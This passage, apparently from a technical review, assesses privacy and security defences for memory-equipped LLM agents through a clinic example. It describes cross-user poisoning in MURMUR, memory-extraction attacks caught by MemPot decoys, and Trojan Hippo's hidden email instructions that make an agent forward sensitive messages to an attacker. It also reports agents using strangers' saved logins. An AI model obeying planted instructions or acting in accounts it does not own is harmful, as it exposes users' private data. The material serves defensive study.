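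The agent first gathers facts, and a second stage decides from those facts alone. The researchers counted a violation when an unsuitable fact got into the gathered material or a message between agents, even if it never reached the final answer. They ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. They instructed every model to share the absolute minimum and put privacy first.

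The table compares one agent that holds everyone's data with a group of agents that each hold one person's data and ask each other for the rest. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One agent: unsuitable facts passed on | One agent: necessary facts gathered | Separate agents: unsuitable facts passed on | Separate agents: necessary facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3 | 90.6 | 11.9 | 69.4 |
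| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8 | 97.0 | 9.2 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1 | 98.0 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3 | 98.7 | 11.4 | 67.5 |

Separate agents leaked less, largely because they shared less information of every kind. Even the best combination of model and arrangement leaked something or missed a necessary fact in 79.6% of runs.

The model leaked private information much more often when it was attached to a useful fact or seemed relevant to the task. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, personal facts unrelated to the task leaked 0.2% of the time. Private details attached to a useful fact, like the reason Hale is busy on Tuesday, leaked 35.7% of the time. Facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision leaked 42.9% of the time. So a model might reliably keep Hale's illness out of a restaurant booking, but a task compartment could do that too. The model is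 much less reliable with the mixed note, where fixed rules are weakest and its judgement would be most useful.

These rates may be too high, because the benchmark is stricter than people. When human reviewers checked 599 of its labels for suitability, they disagreed with 81, and in 80 of those cases they would have allowed the fact. Many of the disagreements concerned private details attached to useful facts. The human check covered only the office IT tasks, not the hospital ones. A language model's votes determined many of the labels for who may know a fact, and those votes matched the human majority 83.5% of the time.

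Gupta and colleagues tried two systems that filter what the single agent has gathered, and both reduced leaks but also removed useful facts. Violations fell from 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone to about 6%, while the share of necessary facts kept fell from 97.0% to 74.6% with one system and 77.9% with the other. A small model trained to respect contextual integrity did worse than the general models, passing on 76.2% of the unsuitable facts.

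For Marsh's booking, the clinic could combine a model's judgement with a fixed limit. The model would read Rao's note, and the software would accept only a date and a yes or no from the model, as IsolateGPT does for messages between apps. This works only when the clinic can specify the answer's format in advance, so it would not help with a free-text summary for Lind.

Gupta and colleagues gave the separate agents private stores and a shared one that all of them could read and write, again using GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the necessary facts, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were, but the share of restricted facts that reached someone who should not have them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%. Messages between agents leaked less, but the agents wrote restricted facts into memory that the wrong people's agents could read. A model can suggest what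 to put in a shared store, but these results are a good reason to require a separate check before anything is published there.

### Cleaning records before the agent stores them

A designer could ask a model to clean each record before it enters shared memory. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Attacker Needed*, but on users' habits rather than their secrets. The task is similar, since in both cases the model must separate what belongs to one person from what is useful to everyone.

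In their opening example, one user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the first user's count. Neither user has done anything wrong, and the second cannot tell that the count covers a different period.

The researchers wrote 34 such habits. Some changed the meaning of a term, others the form of a result, such as rounding a cost, and others how the agent worked, such as counting each patient only once. The researchers then gave the agent later tasks that it had completed correctly without the habit in memory. The table shows how often the stored habit changed the outcome.

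| Tasks | What the agent stored | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack messaging | Conversation | 57% | 6% |
| eICU hospital data | Question, background notes and program | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III hospital data | Question, background notes and program | 60% | 41% |

The cleaner was a language model that rewrote each exchange, keeping the task and removing personal preferences. If it could not separate the two, it stored nothing. In Slack, once the cleaner had removed a habit from the conversation, the agent had nothing left to follow.

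The hospital agent answers questions by writing a program, and it stores the question and program together as an example for later work. The cleaner removed a user's special request from the text, but the request's effect remained in the program. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote a program that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first reading with the last. The cleaner deleted the request for only the size, so the stored question looked ordinary. When a later user asked that question, the agent reused the program and answered 26 instead of −1.

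Rounding takes a single instruction, which a tool could find and remove, but a habit about how to count or compare can shape the whole program, leaving no single line to delete. After cleaning, habits of this second kind still changed 50% of outcomes on eICU, down from 64%, and 41% on MIMIC-III, down from 44%. The agent also copied stored programs more often on MIMIC-III because its tables are more complicated, so even simple habits such as rounding remained there.

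Stored programs could retain secrets in the same way. A query that fetched Hale's results would probably contain his patient number, and a cleaner that edited only the question would leave the number in the query. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent write a new program from the cleaned description instead of reusing the old one. The agent would then save less time by using memory.

The rates measured without cleaning do not estimate how often this happens in practice, because the hospital agent's memory held only five records and returned four for each question, and the researchers deliberately made the earlier and later questions similar. GPT-4o served as both agent and cleaner. A current model might detect a habit inside a program if also asked to rewrite the program.

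The Slack result suggests that a model can usefully clean conversation before storage, at least when a mistake only leaves an unwanted line in a summary. A 6% failure rate would be too high if the cleaner were the only thing stopping Marsh from seeing Hale's diagnosis. The hospital results give less reason for confidence, partly because the mistakes were hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers that looked normal, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

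### Sorting messages by task

The Slack tasks came from MURMUR, a test setting for agents that serve several people in one shared conversation. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built it to study deliberate attacks, which they call cross-user poisoning. The attacker, an ordinary member of the conversation, posts something that sounds like a standing rule, and the agent then applies it when working for other people. The attack can also extract data. In one example, the rule would send the attacker the passport number of anyone who booked a flight.

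Averaged over Slack, office and airline tasks, the attack succeeded in 18.8% of tests with GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, and 84.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. A filter for malicious input reduced the range to between 6.8% and 56.3%. Such filters work poorly here because they look for instructions, and colleagues in a shared conversation regularly give the agent legitimate ones. On the Slack and office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions hidden in tool results at most 1% of the time. But when similar instructions came from another user, it followed them in 98% of the Slack tests and 77% of the office tests.

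Patlan and colleagues then used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort users into groups by task. The agent could read only the messages and tool results from the current group. No attack succeeded in any of the three settings. Task success with GPT-4.1 fell from 81.3% to 66.7% on Slack, partly because the grouping sometimes hid messages that users needed. It fell slightly on airline tasks, from 46.7% to 44.1%, and rose from 72.0% to 75.1% on office tasks.

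Here a model sorts messages into groups, and software enforces the boundaries between them. An attacker could mislead the model by wording a message carefully, since the model sorts messages by what they are about. If Marsh wrote as though she were helping with Hale's prescription, the model might put her in Rao's group, and the defence does not protect against an attacker inside a group. A model could reasonably sort one doctor's own messages into tasks, where a mistake would mostly be an inconvenience. When the groups contain different people, the clinic should decide who belongs to each one and have the software check the login.

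### Identifying the owner of a record

The experiments on saved logins by So and colleagues also tested how far a model can take over decisions about ownership. Writing the owner's name into each note had almost ended the misuse of other people's logins. A designer might hope to get the same effect with less work by telling the agent to use a stored login only if it belongs to the person asking.

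That instruction was much weaker. Without it, DeepSeek used a stranger's login in 31 of 35 runs, GPT-5.4 in 28 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 31. With it, they still did so in 13, 18 and 25 runs. When the notes named their owners, the numbers were 0, 0 and 1. The models could follow the rule when told who owned a note, but often failed when they had to work out the owner themselves.

In another test, a model had to supply the missing names from a list of all the users. It identified the owners of 69% of the unnamed notes, but none of the owners whose usernames were phone numbers. It presumably relied on usernames that resembled people's names.

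Correct names didn't stop the models from acting on a false claim either. When the researchers added an unverified claim that pointed to another person's account, DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 8 of 10. Neither did so without the claim. Marsh, for example, could claim that Rao had asked her to check something.

Letting a model decide who owns a note is therefore unwise. It is also unnecessary, because the software already has the logged-in user's identity when the agent saves the note.

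### Catching extraction with decoy records

A model that reviews requests one at a time can also miss an extraction attack because each request can look innocent. *MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a pattern across many requests. It plants decoy records, known as honeypots, in the agent's memory, written so that an attacker exploring the store will retrieve them often and ordinary users will rarely see them.

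The defence works in four steps.

1. Learn how attackers search. The defender trains a model on a sample of past attack requests so that it can imitate an attacker's next request. Another model simulates ordinary users.
2. Place the decoys. The software looks for positions among the stored embeddings that the imitated attacker tends to retrieve and the simulated users do not.
3. Write the decoys. A language model turns each position into readable text. The software favours text that agrees with harmless background material and does not resemble any private record.
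4. Count. Each time someone makes a request, the software compares the number of decoys retrieved with the number of real records, and adds the result to a running total for that user.

If turn $t$ returns $d_t$ decoys and $n_t$ real records, the total after $T$ turns is

$$\Lambda_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{d_t+\varepsilon}{n_t+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The agent stops answering when the total reaches $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. Here $\alpha$ is the intended rate of false alarms and $\beta$ the intended rate of missed attackers. The researchers set both to 0.1, which gives a threshold of $\log 9$. If Marsh's first request returned three decoys and one real record, the ratio would be about 3. A second request with the same result would bring the product of the ratios to about 9, and the agent would block her. Four real records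 and no decoys would instead count strongly in her favour.

The test ran the defence with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a health-records agent that held 300 records plus decoys equal to 4% of the store. The middle column gives the share of attacks the defence caught when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary users. The last column uses the standard threshold.

| Attack | Attacks caught | Average turns before detection |
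|---|---|---|
| MEXTRA, general version | 81% | 7 |
| MEXTRA, adapted to edit distance | 86% | 8 |
| MEXTRA, adapted to embeddings | 97% | 2 |
| IKEA | 98% | 2 |

A language model that judged each request separately caught none of these attacks at the same false-alarm rate. *MemPot* therefore supports using a model to prepare the decoys in advance and ordinary arithmetic to decide whom to block. The arithmetic adds no delay. With decoys in memory, a shopping agent's success rate fell from 44.6% to 43.8%, and accuracy on questions about Pokémon did not change. The researchers did not report a similar check on medical work, where a misleading decoy could do more harm.

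The defence was weaker on a larger store of medical conversations, where it caught 42% of IKEA attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a hospital group had 1,000 users and one was an attacker, the system would wrongly flag about ten honest people at that rate, and some of them might be in the middle of treating a patient.

Decoys also cannot prevent the first leak. The health-records agent can return up to 32 records in eight turns, and the attacker already has any real ones when the block begins. Lind's innocent request for a summary would leak Hale's data in a single turn. An attacker with several accounts could spread the requests across them so that no account's total reached the threshold.

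Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence and that the defender already has examples of the attack. A new kind of attack might retrieve fewer decoys, and an informed attacker might learn to recognise them. Attackers have learned to recognise decoys on ordinary computer networks. *Demystifying Deception Technology* (2018), a survey of such decoys, describes a method from 2004 for exposing fake mail servers. The attacker sends a message to their own address through the server, and if it never arrives, the server is probably fake.

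## What separation costs in usefulness

A clinic could prevent most of the leaks described so far by giving every doctor a separate memory store, clearing the agent's context after each task and never letting the agent send data outside. The doctors might then stop using the agent, because it would keep losing track of their work and could not book appointments.

Some designers think they can avoid this choice. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting an agent use any memory to answer questions, but not letting memories from outside sources trigger risky actions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) criticises a stricter design because, under that design, legitimate information from outside could never lead to an action.

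The dispute is hard to settle because researchers usually report how many attacks a defence stops. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't measure how much usefulness is lost when nobody is attacking. The existing measurements of usefulness also differ. FIDES could no longer complete many of its tasks, while SEAgent could still complete almost all of them.

### Computing and storage

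Separation slows an agent when it prevents the computer from reusing work. This happens, for example, when a provider stops sharing its prompt cache between users to prevent leaks through timing. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of giving each user a separate cache. The wait for the first word grew by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

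The extra wait depends on how much text different users have in common. In one collection of conversations, the system could reuse 25% of its cached work between users but only 7% within one user's conversations. In another, it could reuse 9% between users and 31% within one user's conversations. The clinic's agent could probably reuse much less cached work if its cache were separated by user, because every doctor's prompt begins with the same standing instructions.

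Chu and colleagues recover part of the loss by sharing only text that their detectors classify as harmless. This cuts the added delay by up to 41%, but it again relies on a model to identify what is private. The separation itself takes almost no time. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), tying each cache entry to its user added 1.33 microseconds per lookup, although the paper does not measure the effect of lost sharing. In *AgenTEE* (2026), running an agent and its model in separate protected virtual machines increased response time by less than 5.15% compared with running them as ordinary programs.

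Separation can also greatly increase storage. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) studied searchable document stores in which people's permissions overlap. Giving each role its own index took 27 times as much storage as one shared index, because a document that several roles may read has to appear in each of their indexes. Splitting by individual user could increase storage more than fiftyfold again, while making searches less than twice as fast. The paper's compromise groups documents by who may read them and allows some duplication. It searched up to six times faster than row-level security on a single index and used 1.4 times the storage.

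### Trojan Hippo

The more serious drawback of separation is that the agent can no longer do some of its work. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured both this loss and the protection gained on the same agent, an email assistant with long-term memory.

The attacker sends the user one email containing hidden instructions. When the agent reads the inbox, the instructions enter its memory and have no visible effect. When the user brings up money, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents in a later session, the agent emails the user's message to the attacker. As with SPORE, a separate store for each user would not prevent this.

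An automated search rewrote the email for each combination of memory design and defence until the attack worked well. The researchers then tested the best version for each combination on 20 new cases, with 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question. The table shows how often the attack succeeded without a defence.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
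| A list of notes that the agent edits | 85% | 15% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Retrieval from past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Past conversations kept in the context window | 100% | 60% |

The order of the sessions affected attack success more than the number of harmless sessions did. With past conversations in the context window, every attack succeeded in 14 of 20 random orderings, and far fewer succeeded in the other six. Attack success did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions rose from 0 to 100.

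These rates are for an attacker who knows the agent's instructions, memory design and tools. When the researchers reused emails written to attack GPT-5-mini against the stronger GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 70% of cases with retrieval but in none with Mem0.

They then tested four defences, each on seven kinds of ordinary task with no attacker present. The first stores only what the user types. The second stops saving to memory for the rest of a session once the agent reads an email. The third cuts every record to 80 characters, which tends to break up planted instructions. The fourth is a coarse form of information flow control, with one label for the whole session. Once the agent reads an email, or retrieves a memory from a session in which it read an email, it cannot send anything.

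The next table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieval from past conversations. Without a defence, this agent completed at least 95% of the tasks of each kind.

| Defence | Tasks it breaks or weakens | Tasks it leaves intact | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store only the user's words | Reusing the agent's own earlier advice (95% to 25%) | Recalling what the user said; all replies to email | 5% |
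| Store nothing once the agent has read email | Recalling anything from that session (100% to 0%); using it in a reply (95% to 0%) | Recall from other sessions; reusing advice; replies the user dictates | 5% |
| Limit records to 80 characters | Replies that draw on earlier conversations (100% to 70%) or on a session with email (95% to 75%); reusing advice (95% to 85%) | Recalling what the user said; replies the user dictates | 30% |
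| Block sending after contact with email | Replies the user dictates (100% to 0%); replies using information from a session with email (95% to 0%) | All recall; reusing advice | 0% |

Most of the other combinations also reduced attack success to between 0% and 5%. The main exception was the 80-character length limit, which made no difference to Gemini's list of notes. Attacks there still succeeded 85% of the time because an instruction can be short enough to fit.

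Each combination had only 20 cases, so 5% is a single success, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 14%. The zero for the fourth defence is more reliable because it follows from the rule itself, provided that the software labels every memory correctly and controls every way of sending data.

The second and fourth defences both left the agent completing an average of 71% of tasks, but they would annoy different people. Someone who reads email and dictates replies would hardly notice the second defence but would find the fourth unbearable. The fourth would suit a user who never sends anything through the agent, who could use it without losing any usefulness.

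That 71% may overstate the fourth defence's usefulness. As Piet and colleagues describe it, the defence should also block replies that combine an email with something the user said in an earlier session, yet the agent scored 100% on those replies.

### An email assistant and a clinic agent

To estimate what a defence costs a particular user, Piet and colleagues weight each kind of task by how often that user needs it:

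$$U=\sum_s w_s u_s,$$

where $w_s$ is the share of the user's work that is task $s$, and $u_s$ is the agent's success rate on it. They provide sets of weights for different users. The "email-heavy" weights suit a personal email assistant. Nobody tested a clinic agent, but the "recall-focused" weights come closest to one that doctors mainly ask about earlier cases.

The second defence, which stores nothing once the agent has read email, breaks two kinds of task. For the email assistant, recalling something from a session with email makes up 15% of the work, and using it in a reply makes up 12%. The defence therefore costs

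$$0.15\times100+0.12\times95=26.4$$

percentage points. In the clinic, each of these tasks is only 4% of the work, so the cost is

$$0.04\times100+0.04\times95=7.8.$$

The same calculation for all four defences, using the success rates for Gemini with retrieval, gives these weighted scores.

| Defence | Email assistant | Clinic agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Store only the user's words | 89.5 | 86.5 |
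| Store nothing once the agent has read email | 72.3 | 91.1 |
| Limit records to 80 characters | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| Block sending after contact with email | 72.3 | 90.1 |

The first two defences both let 5% of attacks through, so the choice between them depends on how useful they leave the agent. The email assistant should prefer the first, because its job is largely to deal with messages from other people, and the second treats those messages as untrusted, which would make it much less useful. The clinic should prefer the second, because most of what its agent has to remember comes from the doctors.

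The comparison depends on treating the clinic's own database as trustworthy. If Rao also opened an outside laboratory's report in most sessions, the second defence would stop the agent from remembering those sessions, and its loss of usefulness would be closer to the email assistant's. The weights are plausible guesses, because Piet and colleagues could not find good enough data on how people use email agents with memory.

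Separate stores for each user, by contrast, suit the email assistant better than the clinic. The email assistant has one owner, so a private store doesn't duplicate information or keep it from colleagues who need it. In the clinic, Rao, Lind and the pharmacist may all be entitled to the same note on Hale. Private stores would need three copies of it, and any correction or deletion would have to be made in all three.

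### Asking the user instead of refusing

An agent can ask the user about outside information instead of simply trusting or discarding it. Asking adds no burden until such information arrives, so the burden is easy to underestimate. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences against memory poisoning on ordinary conversations. They used at most 4.5% more tokens, even when combined, and caused no detectable loss of accuracy. But one of the four, a check on where information came from, never blocked anything because the test treated every message as the user's own.

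Another of Bhowmik's defences used a model to judge whether each retrieved memory looked trustworthy. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer found a good reason for only 2 of 50 such decisions. Accuracy did not noticeably fall, perhaps because the agent had retrieved ten memories for each question and could still answer without one of them.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* tested a source check on work that does depend on outsiders. Six models handled simulated office tasks in which 15 legitimate details, such as a supplier's bank account, appeared only in outside documents. The software labelled these details untrusted and blocked the agent from acting on them until the user approved. With no attacker present, each model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. Three of the models had completed 100% without the defence.

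All six models reached the same figure because the test had 105 relevant requests and 15 outside details, and each detail needed one exchange with the user. After that exchange, the software treated the detail as the user's own statement and never asked about it again. If a pharmacy emailed the clinic a new fax number, the agent would ask Rao about it once, however many prescriptions she later sent there. The number of extra exchanges therefore grows with the number of new outside details rather than the number of requests.

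Cautious models did worse when they were shown the same labels without enforcement. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests without help, and 80 of the 155 questions it asked were about something the user had already told it. This again happened because trusted and untrusted entries were merged.

Asking the user also relies on their attention. With enforcement, no planted detail succeeded against five of the models when the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. Llama 4 Maverick proposed every planted detail it found, and 4.7% succeeded. When the user approved half of the bad requests, the success rate rose to 15.3%. The simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas a busy doctor might copy the fax number from the suspicious email.

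### Better answers and more disclosure

An agent that remembers its user gives better answers, but it can also lead the user to reveal more. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin studied this effect without an attacker in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026). They simulated 300 people, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from a real response to a United States census survey. Each person had 80 conversations with a support agent.

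The agent wrote a summary after every conversation. In one of two conditions, it could read its earlier summaries while talking. At the end, the model behind the agent read the whole record and guessed the attributes. Leakage is the share it guessed correctly, weighted so that closely related attributes don't dominate. Across four models, leakage averaged 59.3% when the agent could use its memory and 53.3% when it could not. Several attributes have only two possible values, so some guesses would have been right without any record, and the difference between the conditions is more informative than the totals.

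The extra leakage comes from a loop in which the agent brings up what it remembers and the user's response gives it more to remember. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the agent gives advice that assumes the user works shifts, and the user confirms this and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. With memory, 38% of the agent's replies carried forward something from an earlier session. Users cannot easily escape the loop, since correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer and refusing to discuss a subject can be a hint.

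The researchers then tried several ways of reducing leakage. The table averages the results for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. A separate model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence (how well they followed from earlier conversations).

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
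| Memory, users never state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, users give no hints either | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory, with summaries anonymised before storage | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, agent told not to mention or assume attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Stricter filtering of what users said reduced both leakage and quality, until the agent was no more useful than one without memory. Anonymising the summaries kept most of the agent's helpfulness but lost most of its coherence, because it could not follow up on details that had been removed.

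The last row is the exception, because a short instruction reduced leakage to the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. The agent could still use what people had asked for, tried or preferred, but it stopped repeating their personal details. Any provider could easily adopt this, though it would be a poor defence against theft because the record still exists. SPORE extracted nearly a third of an agent's records despite a written warning. The instruction also worked less reliably against a stronger model reading the record. When Kimi K3 guessed the attributes from Qwen's records, leakage fell only from 62% to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance.

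A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played all the people in these tests and also scored the replies. Real people might be more or less guarded, so Kaneko and colleagues ran a pilot in which eight people each had 30 conversations about their own lives. The agent's memory was switched on or off every five sessions, starting with it on. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight attributes.

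For all eight people, the agent first guessed more attributes correctly with its memory on, for a total of 31 compared with 7 with it off. Participants confirmed 11% of the details the agent mentioned while its memory was on, whereas simulated users under a similar restriction confirmed 2%, so the simulation may understate how readily people confirm things. Kaneko and colleagues regard eight people as enough to suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. The pilot did not measure answer quality, so the evidence that filtering makes an agent less useful comes only from simulated users.
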